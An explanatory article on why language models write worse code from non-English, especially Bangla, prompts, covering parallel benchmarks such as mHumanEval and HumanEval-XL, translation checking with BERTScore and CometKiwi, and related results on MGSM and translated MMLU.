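# Why language models write worse code from non-English prompts, and how the gap is measured

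## What is compared when the language of a coding prompt changes

Many large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text, can write software from a description in ordinary language. Most tests of this ability use descriptions in English. When the same requests are written in Bangla, Hindi or Zulu, the resulting code tends to fail more often, though not for every model or language. The cross-lingual gap is the difference in a model's score on the same tasks when only the language of the request changes.

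For example, the two prompts below ask for a function that detects leap years. They differ only in the sentence that describes the task, which is in English in one and Bangla in the other.

```python
def is_leap(year):
    """Return True if the given year is a leap year, otherwise False."""

def is_leap(year):
    """প্রদত্ত বছরটি অধিবর্ষ হলে True, অন্যথায় False ফেরত দিন।"""
```

Both versions face the same tests. Each test is a line of Python that calls the function and checks its answer:

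```python
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(1900) == False
assert is_leap(2000) == True
```

A year divisible by 4 is a leap year, but a century year must also be divisible by 400. NYU's *Python Assignment 1B*, a beginners' exercise, explains the rule with 1900, which was not a leap year, and 2000, which was. A teaching script from Williams College applies it with three checks, for divisibility by 4, 100 and 400.

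Raihan, Anastasopoulos and Zampieri (2024), in *mHumanEval*, gave a version of this task to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and reported a perfect answer to the English prompt. When the same request was in Nyanja, a language of Malawi and Zambia, the model wrote `sindikiza` where Python needs `print`. Python has no function of that name, so the program breaks. The program also wrongly rejects the year 2000, because it accepts only years divisible by 4 and not by 100. One program cannot show whether Nyanja caused this second fault, since a model's answers vary between attempts and GPT-3.5 might also drop the 400-year rule after an English prompt.

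Every such task involves a prompt language, which is the human language of the description, and a programming language, which the model has to answer in. In the leap-year task, the prompt language changes from English to Bangla while the programming language stays Python.

### From a description to a tested program

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₙ, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2023) describe in *CodeGeeX* how a model learns these probabilities. It repeatedly predicts the next token in existing code, and training adjusts it to assign a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

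A model writes a program by repeating the prediction step. A sampling procedure picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022, *MultiPL-E*). A setting called temperature controls how strongly the procedure favours the most likely tokens. The model may continue past the end of the function, so *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) cuts the output at signs that something new has begun, such as the start of another function.

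The model generates each token of the program based on all the text before it, including the task description. Replacing an English sentence with a Bangla one can therefore change the probability of every token in the program, even those unrelated to human language. Ordinary sampling also does not check the output against the programming language's grammar, so the model can write `sindikiza` where `print` should be.

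Researchers run the generated code to check whether it is correct. Earlier work often compared its text with a reference solution, for instance using BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, but the same function can be written in many ways. Chen and colleagues plotted BLEU scores for correct and incorrect programs and found that the two groups overlapped heavily. They argued for measuring functional correctness instead, which counts a program as correct if it passes all the unit tests for its task. Because generated code can do damage, they ran it in a sandbox, which isolates it from the host machine and the network.

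Cassano and colleagues give an example that shows how strict this standard is. The task is to find the largest negative and the smallest positive integer in a list, using Python's empty value `None` wherever there is no such number. The program, written by OpenAI's code model Codex, collects the negative numbers, replaces the collection with `None` if it is empty, and then tries to take the maximum of `None`, which raises an error. The program handles a list containing −2, but it fails two of the three tests shown because their lists have no negative numbers. It therefore counts as wrong, with no credit for the cases it handles. Scores are then averaged over tasks, usually as pass@1, the estimated chance that a single generated program passes every test.

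Passing a test suite is weaker evidence than failing one. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) extended the tests of a widely used benchmark, and almost all scores dropped. Too few tests can also hide a gap between prompt languages. If the leap-year suite tested only 2023 and 2024, the Nyanja program would pass despite its missing rule.

### HumanEval and MBPP

Most of the Bangla measurements rest on two English benchmarks from 2021. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI wrote HumanEval to test Codex. It has 164 tasks, all written by hand, because Codex had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, where solutions to many existing exercises were already available. Each task has these parts:

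- a signature, the line that gives the function's name and its inputs;
- a docstring, the description in quotation marks under the signature;
- in most tasks, a few examples of inputs and expected outputs inside the docstring;
- a reference solution, which the model does not see;
- unit tests, 7.7 per task on average, which the model does not see either.

The model gets the signature and the docstring and has to write the rest. (*mHumanEval* gives three tests per task, but the average of 7.7 comes from the original paper.)

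*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced Google's MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems. Crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge wrote its 974 tasks, each with a short problem statement, a solution and three tests. Most of the statements were a single sentence, and some were vague even in English; one asked for the number of squares in a rectangle. The team therefore checked and edited a subset by hand and kept 426 tasks. On 100 tasks that appear in both the original and the edited version, the pass rate rose from 63 to 79 percent, a large change with no translation involved. The edits also changed function signatures and tests, so wording does not explain the whole rise.

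The two benchmarks also differ in what the model sees. An original MBPP prompt includes the three tests later used to score the answer. Cassano and colleagues considered hidden tests a much better method and removed the tests from their MBPP prompts. This choice matters a good deal when comparing prompt languages, because a model can read the tests whatever language the task is described in. For example, *Barrier Breakers at BLP-2025 Task 2* (Jalil, Saha and Seym, 2025) shows a Bangla task that asks for the magnitude of a complex number. The Bangla sentence comes with the function name `len_complex` and a test in which the inputs 3 and 4 give 5.0. A model that could not read the sentence at all might still guess the task from the name and the test.

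mHumanEval translates the problem descriptions in HumanEval into 204 languages and keeps the tests unchanged. MBPP-Bangla does the same for MBPP in Bangla. Translators also leave English names and Python symbols as they are, so a "Bangla prompt" is usually a mix of these and Bangla prose.

### Benchmarks that vary the programming language

In research on code generation, "multilingual" usually refers to programming languages, and some benchmarks with the word in their titles have prompts only in English. For example, Cassano and colleagues' "multi-language" benchmark translates HumanEval and MBPP from Python into 18 other programming languages. Their software translates the signatures and tests but keeps the description in English, changing only technical terms, so that a Python "list" may become a C++ "vector".

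HumanEval-X, which Zheng and colleagues built to test their model CodeGeeX, works the same way. It has the 164 HumanEval tasks in each of Python, C++, Java, JavaScript and Go, for a total of 820. The docstrings differ between versions only in details such as quotation marks and the spelling of `True` and `None`. In *MultiPL-E MBPP*, a documentation page for the testing tool EvalScope, "cross-lingual evaluation" means evaluation across 18 programming languages.

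*HumanEval-XL* (Peng, Chai and Li, 2024) varies both the language of the prompt and the programming language. It has 80 problems for each combination of 23 prompt languages and 12 programming languages, for a total of 22,080 prompts.

| Benchmark | Prompt languages | Programming languages |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, MBPP | 1 | 1 |
| HumanEval-X | 1 | 5 |
| MultiPL-E | 1 | 19, with Python |
| HumanEval-XL | 23 | 12 |
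| mHumanEval | 204 | 25 |

Only the last two rows can show a cross-lingual gap, and only if the benchmark is parallel, meaning that it asks for the same function, under the same tests, in every prompt language. Peng and colleagues point out that ODEX, an earlier benchmark with four prompt languages, is not parallel. If a model scores lower on ODEX's Russian tasks than on its Spanish ones, the Russian tasks may simply be harder.

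### Where Bangla stands among the world's languages

Papers on the gap sort languages by how much data exists for them, and most use the six classes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). That study classified languages by how much labelled and unlabelled data they have. Labelled data is text or speech that people have annotated for a particular task, which the team measured by counting entries in two large catalogues of datasets. Unlabelled data is plain text, which they measured by the number of Wikipedia pages. The right-hand column gives the plainer labels that Raihan and colleagues use in *mHumanEval*.

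| Class | Name | Languages | Examples | Label in mHumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Winners | 7 | English, Spanish, Japanese | High |
| 4 | Underdogs | 18 | Russian, Korean, Hindi | Mid to high |
| 3 | Rising Stars | 28 | Bangla, Indonesian, Hebrew | Mid |
| 2 | Hopefuls | 19 | Zulu, Lao, Irish | Low to mid |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | 222 | Bhojpuri, Cherokee, Telugu | Low |
| 0 | Left-Behinds | 2,191 | Nyanja, Sinhala, Dahalo | Rare |

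Class 4 languages have about as much plain text as class 5 languages but fewer labelled datasets. Class 3 languages have a strong web presence but too little labelled data. Class 2 languages have a small set of labelled datasets, class 1 languages have almost none, and class 0 languages have almost no plain text or labelled data.

Bangla has more than 240 million native speakers, far more than Dutch or Hungarian, which sit a class above it. Because Bangla is in the middle of the scale, papers label it differently. *TigerCoder* (Raihan, Anastasopoulos and Zampieri, 2025) treats it as a low-resource language and stresses how few datasets and benchmarks it has for code. *Overview of BLP-2025 Task 2* (Raihan, Jawad and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition in Bangla code generation, calls it mid-resource. The labels differ even though the papers share a lead author and appeared three months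 apart, because either label fits a language with plenty of web text but few datasets.

The classes are a rough guide for coding. They date from 2020 and count datasets without regard to size. The most important factor here is how often Bangla instructions appear next to working programs in a model's training data, and neither axis measures it.

### Three questions behind one number

A gap is the difference between two scores, and its meaning depends on how those scores were obtained. To isolate the effect of language, a researcher must keep the model, tasks, tests, function names and number of attempts fixed and change only the language of the description. In *TigerCoder*, Raihan and colleagues first ask how well models maintain their coding quality when the natural-language part of the prompt is in Bangla rather than English. Parallel benchmarks are designed for this comparison, but they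 depend on accurate translation. If the translator drops a condition, the resulting errors will count as the model's failures.

How well a model understands Bangla is harder to establish. A model that programs badly will score low in any prompt language, so the Bangla score needs the English score on the same tasks as a control. The share of tasks that the model reliably solves from English but fails from Bangla is a better measure of comprehension than the raw Bangla score. Raihan and colleagues present their evaluation as one that separates programming competence from Bangla comprehension. Pairing the scores removes much of the effect of programming competence, but the remaining failures are not all failures of comprehension. The Nyanja program checked for division by 4 and by 100, so the model had evidently understood the request for leap years, but `sindikiza` stopped the program from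 running. A model can also pass without understanding the prompt if a function name or a visible test gives the task away. A study of comprehension would have to remove such clues and examine the wrong programs one by one, or else ask the model directly what the task is.

How much a Bangla-speaking user loses in practice depends on how they work. *TigerCoder* treats a single attempt as the default experience, but a programmer can also run the code, paste the error message back and try again. Jalil and colleagues tested several such workflows on the competition's tasks. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, solved 54.4 percent of them from plain Bangla prompts and 54.6 percent when Google Translate first translated the prompts into English. With one of the task's tests in the prompt, it solved 79.0 percent. When it could also run its program and retry up to five times to fix it,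 it solved 85.0 percent.

These results have no English counterpart, so they do not show how much of the user's loss the better workflow recovers. English speakers can also supply a test and retry, and would probably benefit from it. Answering the user's question requires comparing the complete workflows of Bangla and English speakers, with the same tools and number of retries. If Bangla speakers normally translate their requests before sending them, their workflow should include that step.

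## The evidence that English prompts work better outside coding

In *TigerCoder*, Raihan and colleagues cite studies which found that language models often do better with English prompts, but they point out that these studies did not look at code. The evidence comes mostly from arithmetic, multiple-choice exams and factual questions, and on some of these tests the newest models do almost as well in other languages as in English.

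### Grade-school mathematics

*Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (Shi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test called Multilingual Grade School Math (MGSM). Professional translators put 250 English word problems, each with two to eight steps, into ten other languages, including Bangla (called Bengali in most of these sources). The translators signed a declaration that they would not use machine translation, and another translator checked a random sample. The answers use the digits 0 to 9 in every language.

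The team tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Each prompt included up to six worked examples, and the model wrote out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). For the Bangla problems, the model reasoned in either Bangla or English. In a third condition, Google Translate first translated the problem into English.

In *Is Translation All You Need?* (2024), Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran the same problems on two later chat models, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Meta's Llama 2. They gave the models no worked examples and did not test the English originals. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

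| Model | English original | Bangla, reasoning in Bangla | Bangla, reasoning in English | Bangla translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 53.6 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 41.2 |
| PaLM 540B | 62.4 | 46.0 | 46.4 | 53.2 |
| ChatGPT | not tested | 20.8 | 52.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | not tested | 9.2 | 10.4 | 51.6 |

GPT-3 solved 134 problems in English and 16 in Bangla. When the Bangla problems were machine-translated into English, it solved 103, so it could do the arithmetic in at least 87 of the 234 problems it failed in Bangla. Part of the low Bangla score may be due to a shortage of worked examples, because in some languages six did not fit into GPT-3's prompt and it was given fewer.

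PaLM's gap was much smaller, at 41 problems, although English made up 78 percent of its training text and Bangla only 0.006 percent. It did about as well in Bangla as in French, which had several hundred times as much text. Shi and colleagues found no strong correlation between a language's share of the training data and PaLM's score, and concluded that large models can carry over some of what they learn from one language to another. Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Llama 2 scored lower in languages whose syntax is further from English, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.84, though the correlations cover only ten languages.

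ChatGPT could evidently read many Bangla problems that it failed to solve when reasoning in Bangla. Instructions to reason in English raised its score from 20.8 to 52.8 percent, even though the problems were still in Bangla. The same change made almost no difference to Llama 2, which improved only when the problem itself was in English.

MGSM has since become too easy to distinguish between strong models. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) lists scores of 87.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 89.3 percent for its o3-mini, and describes the test as saturated. Small models still did clearly better in English that year. In *Best-of-L* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 solved 80.4 percent of the problems in English and an average of 64.0 percent across the languages tested. The researchers left out Bangla, Swahili and Telugu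 because multilingual models do poorly in them, so the average across all of MGSM's languages would probably have been lower.

### Translated knowledge tests

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, with four options per question. OpenAI translated it by machine for its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and warned that some translations had lost subtle information, which could lower scores, while others kept proper nouns in English, which could raise them. OpenAI later hired professional translators to translate the exam into 14 languages, including Bangla, and OpenAI and Anthropic have used these versions to compare how models perform across languages.

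According to an early version of Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual Support*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 90.1 percent of the questions correctly in English and 77.4 percent in Bangla. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 81.5 and 59.4 percent. Later versions instead express each score as a percentage of the same model's English score. The table combines the version Anthropic published in October 2025 with the revisions it had made by June and November 2026.

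| Model | Bangla | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72.9 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 46.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.9 | 89.3 | 83.9 | 64.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 92.4 | 78.3 | 52.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.4 | 96.7 | 91.1 | 79.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.4 | 96.6 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97.2 | 98.5 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
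| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 12.7 percentage points lower in Bangla than in English. For Claude Fable 5.2, the gap is 0.8 percent of its English score, which is at most 0.8 points because scores cannot exceed 100.

The last four rows come from a different edition of the exam, *Global MMLU* (2024). It began with machine translations into 41 languages but uses OpenAI's professional translations for Bangla, Swahili and Yoruba, so the older and newer figures for these three languages are based on the same translations.

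The test conditions changed, however. Anthropic ran the newest models at their highest reasoning effort and excluded questions that its safety classifiers had blocked or the model had left unanswered, which made up at most 1.7 percent of the total. More reasoning can by itself narrow the gap between languages. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b scored 8.1 points lower in Bangla than in French at low effort, and 3.7 points lower at high effort. The card has no English scores for this test. People who use a low effort setting to get quick answers may therefore see a larger gap than the published one.

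The exam has also become too easy for the best models. OpenAI called the translated MMLU saturated in *Introducing IndQA* (2025), and scores near the maximum leave little room for a difference between languages. OpenAI had already described GPT-5's results on it as generally on par with existing models. The language-industry publication Slator reported in *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* that the reasoning version of GPT-5 did marginally better in Bangla than its predecessor, o3.

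The remaining gap is mostly in smaller models and in languages with less data than Bangla. Claude Haiku 5.5 keeps 95.4 percent of its English score in Bangla but only 87.0 percent in Yoruba. Translation scores also vary among languages with little data. On a hard set of translation tasks in *M-GATE* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 out of 1 for Maltese, 0.81 for Assamese (a close relative of Bangla), and 0.64 for Quechua. That test has no English baseline, so it compares these languages only with one another.

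### Factual questions about India

Of the studies that Raihan and colleagues cite, *Better To Ask in English?* (Rohera, Ginimav and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the Bangla case. It tested models on 200 questions about India's history, geography, politics, literature and economics, in English and in 19 Indian languages. The questions were written in English and then translated. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, compared each answer with a reference answer and rated its factual accuracy from 1 to 5.

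| Model | English | Bangla |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.69 | 2.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.35 | 1.95 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.11 | 1.59 |

These differences are large, and they appear on questions where one might expect Indian languages to have an advantage. For example, GPT-4o correctly dated the founding of the Bahmani Sultanate, a medieval kingdom in southern India, to 1347 when asked in English, but gave 1431 when asked in Marathi.

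The study supports a general English advantage less strongly than its conclusion suggests. All three models in the table are small, and the team lacked the resources to run GPT-4o in Bangla. In Hindi, GPT-4o scored 4.32, compared with 4.24 in English, even though the paper states that English beats every Indian language on every measure. The paper also reports that larger models gain little in low-resource languages, but from the smaller Gemma model to the larger, the Bangla score rose by 1.10 and the English score by 0.58.

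The scoring also has problems. The published columns for Odia and Urdu are identical in every row, to two decimal places, so at least one of them is probably wrong. No human checked the ratings. If the judging model reads Bangla less well than English, that could account for some of the difference.

### When the original language works better

Other results are similar to GPT-4o's Hindi score. Liu and colleagues collected requests that people had sent to ChatGPT and posted on the website ShareGPT, up to 100 in each of ten languages. Each model answered the original request and an English translation of it. Google Translate translated the second answer back into the user's language, and GPT-4o rated both answers from 1 to 10.

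Llama 2 did better with the translated requests in all ten languages. ChatGPT did better with the originals in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish, and its results in languages with less data were mixed. The answers to the translated requests were also machine-translated, so translation errors in those answers may explain some of the originals' advantage.

One explanation is that many of the requests require local knowledge. GPT-4o classified 30 to 74 percent of them this way, depending on the language. But when Liu and colleagues looked only at these requests, Llama 2 still did better with translation in every language, and ChatGPT often did in the languages with less data. For requests that require local knowledge, prompts in the original language seem to work better only if the model is good at that language.

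Results on school exams are similar. The M3Exam benchmark uses real exam questions from different countries, such as one about a Swahili proverb, which may lose its meaning in English. On its language and social science questions, translating them into English helped Llama 2 in every language tested, but it hurt Qwen1.5-72B and Yi-34B, two models with strong Chinese, when the questions were in Chinese. On the Chinese version of MGSM, where culture hardly matters, Qwen solved 83.2 percent of the problems when it reasoned in Chinese and 81.6 percent after translation into English. The difference is four problems out of 250, which is too small to establish an advantage for Chinese, but there is no sign of an advantage for English either.

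Newer tests of cultural knowledge do not measure the gap. For IndQA, OpenAI had 261 experts write 2,278 questions directly in 12 languages, including Bangla. The questions differ between languages, so OpenAI advises against comparing scores across them.

### What changes when the answer is a program

A model given a Bangla coding prompt still writes Python, whose keywords are English words, and the program should look much the same as one written from an English prompt. ChatGPT lost many MGSM points because it reasoned in Bangla, but it does not have to write Bangla to produce a function, so the gap should be smaller for code than for mathematics. That difference could shrink if the model plans in Bangla before it starts on the code, or if the prompt language leaks into the program, as it did when GPT-3.5 wrote `sindikiza` for `print`.

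Writing code also requires more exact reading than answering multiple-choice questions. A model that understands half of an MMLU question can often rule out some of the options, and even blind guessing scores 25 percent, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose that a model always answers correctly when it knows the answer and otherwise picks one of the four options at random. Claude 3.5 Haiku's scores of 81.5 percent in English and 59.4 percent in Bangla would then mean that it knew about 75 and 46 percent of the answers, a gap of 29 points instead of 22. Guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes its tests, and misreading one condition can fail the whole task. However, English function names or sample tests in the prompt can reveal what the program should do.

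Scoring is more reliable for code in one respect, because the tests run the program and the prompt's language doesn't affect them. This avoids the doubt about the judge in Rohera and colleagues' study. Most coding exercises also need little local knowledge, which removes one reason for prompts in the original language to do better than English ones.

These considerations conflict, so the size of the gap for code has to be measured. In *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts*, Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues (2026) expected that translation into English might help with code, because Liu and colleagues had found that it can help on language tasks. On problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site, translation raised the median accuracy of the open models and lowered that of the closed ones.

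## Translating the tasks and checking the translations

Researchers usually build parallel code benchmarks by translating English tasks, and translation mistakes affect the scores. If a translation omits a condition, the gap looks larger than it is. A translation can also be clearer than a vague original, which makes the gap look smaller.

### Errors in a professionally translated test

Professional translators make such mistakes too. They produced MGSM, the mathematics test on which GPT-3 scored 47 points lower in Bangla than in English. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined it and found translations that changed the answer. These are four of their German examples:

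| English original | Meaning of the German version |
|---|---|
| Every second glass costs 60 percent of the price | Each additional glass costs 60 percent of the price |
| How many girls are not in the scouts? | How many girls are in the scouts? |
| Round the prices to the nearest dollar | Round the prices up to the next dollar |
| An orange costs 5 less than a watermelon | An orange costs 5 times less than a watermelon |

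The team used models to find the errors. When most strong models failed a translated question, Gemini 2.5 Pro translated it again and checked that the new version kept the relevant facts. The team then tested the models on the new version. If the models still failed, the team repeated the process or, where the English question was ambiguous, reworded the English question. In total, the team changed 22 of the 250 English questions.

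They also replaced the script that extracted the final number from each answer. The old script misread French numbers such as 2.000 (two thousand) and could not handle Bengali digits. The table shows how many percentage points each model scored below its English result before and after both corrections.

| Model | French, before | French, after | Bangla, before | Bangla, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
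| GPT-5 | 17.6 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.2 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.4 | −0.4 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 13.2 | 2.0 | 15.2 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.6 | 2.0 | 53.2 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.2 | 4.0 | 20.4 | 11.6 |

The new script raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points and the corrected questions raised it by another 8.4, while its English score rose by 2. Gemma 3 27B's large gap in Bangla came mainly from Bengali digits, which are unrelated to translation.

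But translation errors cannot explain the largest gaps. GPT-5 solved 94.4 percent of the Bangla problems before they were corrected, so translation errors made at most 5.6 percent of them unsolvable, and most of GPT-3's 47-point gap must have other causes. After the corrections, Gemma 3 12B still scores 11.6 points lower in Bangla than in English.

The method also has two weaknesses. If strong models misunderstand a correct translation, the team will reword it until the models succeed, which could make the corrected gap slightly too small. The method also misses errors that models can work around. One German question had "Thursday" in place of "Tuesday", but most models guessed the intended day, and the team found the mistake only by reading the question. Even so, later researchers have adopted the corrected test. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) uses it because errors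 in the original make gaps between languages hard to estimate.

### Machine translation with automatic checks

Peng and colleagues built HumanEval-XL almost entirely by machine. They extracted the English description from each task, and GPT-4 translated it into the other languages and then back into English. They compared each back-translation with the original using BERTScore, a similarity measure, and kept the translation if the score was above 0.95. Otherwise GPT-4 tried again, up to a limit of three tries, and they discarded the task if none passed. Finally, they ran rule-based checks, read a random sample and corrected the problems they found.

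Only 80 tasks remained, about half of HumanEval. Each appears in all 23 languages, but these are the tasks that GPT-4 could translate into the 22 other languages and back with little change. Tasks with intricate descriptions are probably harder to translate and easier to misread, so the gap on these 80 may be smaller than on the full set. The benchmark also leaves out Bangla and every language in classes 0 to 2. Peng and colleagues included GPT-4 among the models they evaluated, so it was tested on its own translations, which may have given it an advantage.

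For mHumanEval, Raihan and colleagues generated 13 candidate translations of each prompt. They extracted the docstring text by hand from all 164 tasks and translated it with GPT-4o, Google Translate and NLLB, Meta's translation model for low-resource languages. GPT-4o produced three candidates per prompt, and the other two systems produced five each. The team translated each candidate back into English to compute its BERTScore, and also scored it with CometKiwi, which needs no back-translation. They kept the candidate with the highest average of the two scores.

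This procedure has no minimum score, so every language keeps all 164 tasks, even when all the candidates for a task are poor. It is also weakest for the languages whose translations most need checking. Google Translate supported only 108 of the 204 languages, so the other 96 had only eight candidates per prompt. For the 104 languages where CometKiwi was unavailable, the choice depended on BERTScore alone.

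### What BERTScore and CometKiwi measure

BERTScore compares two texts in the same language, here the original English description and the back-translation. A language model called BERT turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector, that reflects its meaning in context. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is close to 1 when the model treats them as near-synonyms. Each token in the back-translation is matched with the most similar token in the original, and the average of these similarities is the precision, P. Matching in the other direction gives the recall, R. The final score combines them:

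F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

Averaging can let a serious error through. Suppose a description has 20 tokens. Nineteen match perfectly, and one is a wrong word with a similarity of 0.6 to the right one. Precision and recall are both 19.6 / 20, so the score is 0.98, well above the threshold of 0.95. The same error would fail the check only in a description of eight tokens or fewer. (In practice, a wrong word also changes the vectors of its neighbours a little.) "Tuesday" and "Thursday" probably have a similarity well above 0.6, as do many pairs of technical terms.

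Back-translation can miss translation errors. Raihan and colleagues give an example in which "prime number" was translated into Zulu as *inombolo eyinhloko*, which means "primary number", and GPT-4o then wrote a function that finds significant digits. If a translation system turned the Zulu phrase back into "prime number", the back-translation would match the original, so the error would go unnoticed. A good translation also gets a low score if the system makes a mistake translating it back, which is more likely for languages it handles badly.

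CometKiwi avoids this by comparing the original directly with the translation. It is a neural network trained to predict the scores that people gave to machine translations, by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the human score. It therefore estimates how good a person would consider the translation overall, not whether a programmer could write the right function from it. One wrong noun in an otherwise fluent paragraph may lower the score only slightly, even if it changes the task.

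The table shows the average scores of the translations chosen for mHumanEval.

| Language | Class | BERTScore | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (untranslated) | 5 | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Spanish | 5 | 0.980 | 0.919 |
| Bangla | 3 | 0.942 | 0.849 |
| Zulu | 2 | 0.913 | 0.765 |
| Sinhala | 0 | 0.859 | 0.560 |
| Nyanja | 0 | 0.799 | not available |

Before Raihan and colleagues selected the highest-scoring of 13 translations for each task, the average BERTScore for Bangla was between 0.872 and 0.880, depending on the translation system. They treat the rise to 0.942 as an improvement in quality, but some of the rise would occur even if the translations were equally good, because picking the highest of 13 imprecise scores raises the average.

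### Prompts sorted by translation quality

Raihan and colleagues also used the two scores to sort the prompts in mHumanEval. They collected the 500 best translations, the 500 worst and a random 500, and tested eight models on each set. The table shows pass@1, in percent, for four of the models.

| Model | Best 500 | Random 500 | Worst 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87 | 78 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 86 | 59 | 31 |
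| Aya | 60 | 47 | 42 |
| WizardCoder | 63 | 16 | 0 |

Bad translation may not fully explain GPT-4o's drop from 87 to 48 percent, because the two sets of prompts differ in language as well as in translation quality. The best 500 prompts are all in class 5 languages, and the worst 500 are all in classes 0 and 1, where a model would probably do worse even with flawless translations. English is one of the 204 languages and has the highest average on both measures, so up to 164 of the best 500 may be untranslated originals. The two sets may also contain different tasks.

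The differences between models suggest that language matters a great deal here. Aya, which was trained for many languages but not specifically for code, solved 42 percent of the 500 worst prompts, so those prompts must have contained enough information to solve the task, whether in the translation or in other clues such as the function name. Bad translation alone therefore cannot explain why WizardCoder, a code model with very little non-English training text, solved none of the 500. On the best prompts, WizardCoder did slightly better than Aya.

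To isolate the effect of translation quality, a researcher would have to keep the language and tasks fixed. For example, they could run a model on the best and worst of the 13 candidates for each Bangla prompt. Any difference in pass@1 would then come from the translation.

### Translation by people

For MBPP-Bangla, Raihan and colleagues had two native Bangla speakers, each with a TOEFL score above 100, independently translate all 974 tasks. They asked the translators to get the meaning right first, then make the text natural and brief. A third native speaker, who could program in all five of the benchmark's programming languages, merged the two drafts of each task into one prompt. This reviewer looked for literal mistranslations and inconsistent terminology, checked the conditions, data types and boundary cases against the tests, and chose the simplest correct wording.

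Two independent drafts are useful because differences between them point to doubtful passages. Checking the translation against the tests is even more useful, since it compares the text with what the program has to do, not just with another text. However, this check can also favour Bangla. Many of the original MBPP statements are vague, and the team kept all 974. If the reviewer noticed from the tests that a statement lacked a detail and added it to the Bangla version, the Bangla prompt would be more informative than the English one, and the measured gap would be too small.

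In *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts*, Afrin, Midolo and colleagues (2026) translated CoderEval, a benchmark of 230 Python and 230 Java tasks from open-source projects, into Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian. GPT-4 drafted each translation, and team members who were native speakers and software engineering researchers corrected every draft. They put quotation marks around words that should stay in English, fixed mistranslated terms and removed code or context that GPT-4 had added.

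Most of their examples concern technical words. GPT-4 translated "decorator", a Python function that modifies another function, into Italian as *decoratore*, but the team preferred to keep the English term. In Spanish, GPT-4 translated "key", the label under which a Python dictionary stores a value, as *clave*. These errors are milder than the one in Zulu. Some Spanish-speaking programmers use *clave* for a dictionary key, and a capable model can probably infer the English term from either translation. The unwanted additions may be more serious, because extra code or context can reveal part of the solution.

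The function signatures stayed in English because the tests call each function by its name. The translators were told to translate literally and add nothing, which reduced the risk that they would clarify a vague task. But they worked from GPT-4's draft, and subtle mistakes are easy to miss in a fluent draft. Afrin and colleagues acknowledge that several independent translators per language would have been more reliable.

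### How much human correction matters

Raihan and colleagues concluded that people and machines translate coding prompts about equally well. mHumanEval includes machine translations and an expert version in 15 languages, including Bangla, Zulu and the English originals. For the expert version, volunteers who were native speakers with a background in computing translated the prompts, and expert programmers checked them. The BERTScores of the human and machine versions differed by at most 0.02, and the CometKiwi scores by at most 0.03. The annotators reported no significant problems with terminology in the machine translations, which the team attributes to HumanEval docstrings being mostly general descriptions with few specialised terms.

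Afrin and colleagues consider manual correction necessary, and they criticise HumanEval-XL for unverified translations. (This is too harsh, since Peng and colleagues did read and correct a random sample.)

The similar scores are weak evidence that the translations are equally good. Both measures can miss a single wrong word, which is the kind of error in dispute. The machine translations also had an unfair advantage because the team selected them for high scores on these same measures. *mHumanEval* also contains evidence against the conclusion. Its error analysis attributes many failures to translated words such as "string" and "list" that lost their technical meaning, and the "prime number" error occurred in Zulu, one of the languages with an expert version.

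But Afrin and colleagues did not measure the benefit of their corrections either, because they ran the models only on the corrected prompts. The two benchmarks also contain different kinds of text. HumanEval describes small, self-contained functions, while CoderEval's tasks come from real projects and mention classes and libraries, so they contain more terms that a machine could mistranslate. Human correction may therefore matter more for CoderEval. A direct test would run the same models on the machine and expert versions of mHumanEval and compare their pass@1 in each language.

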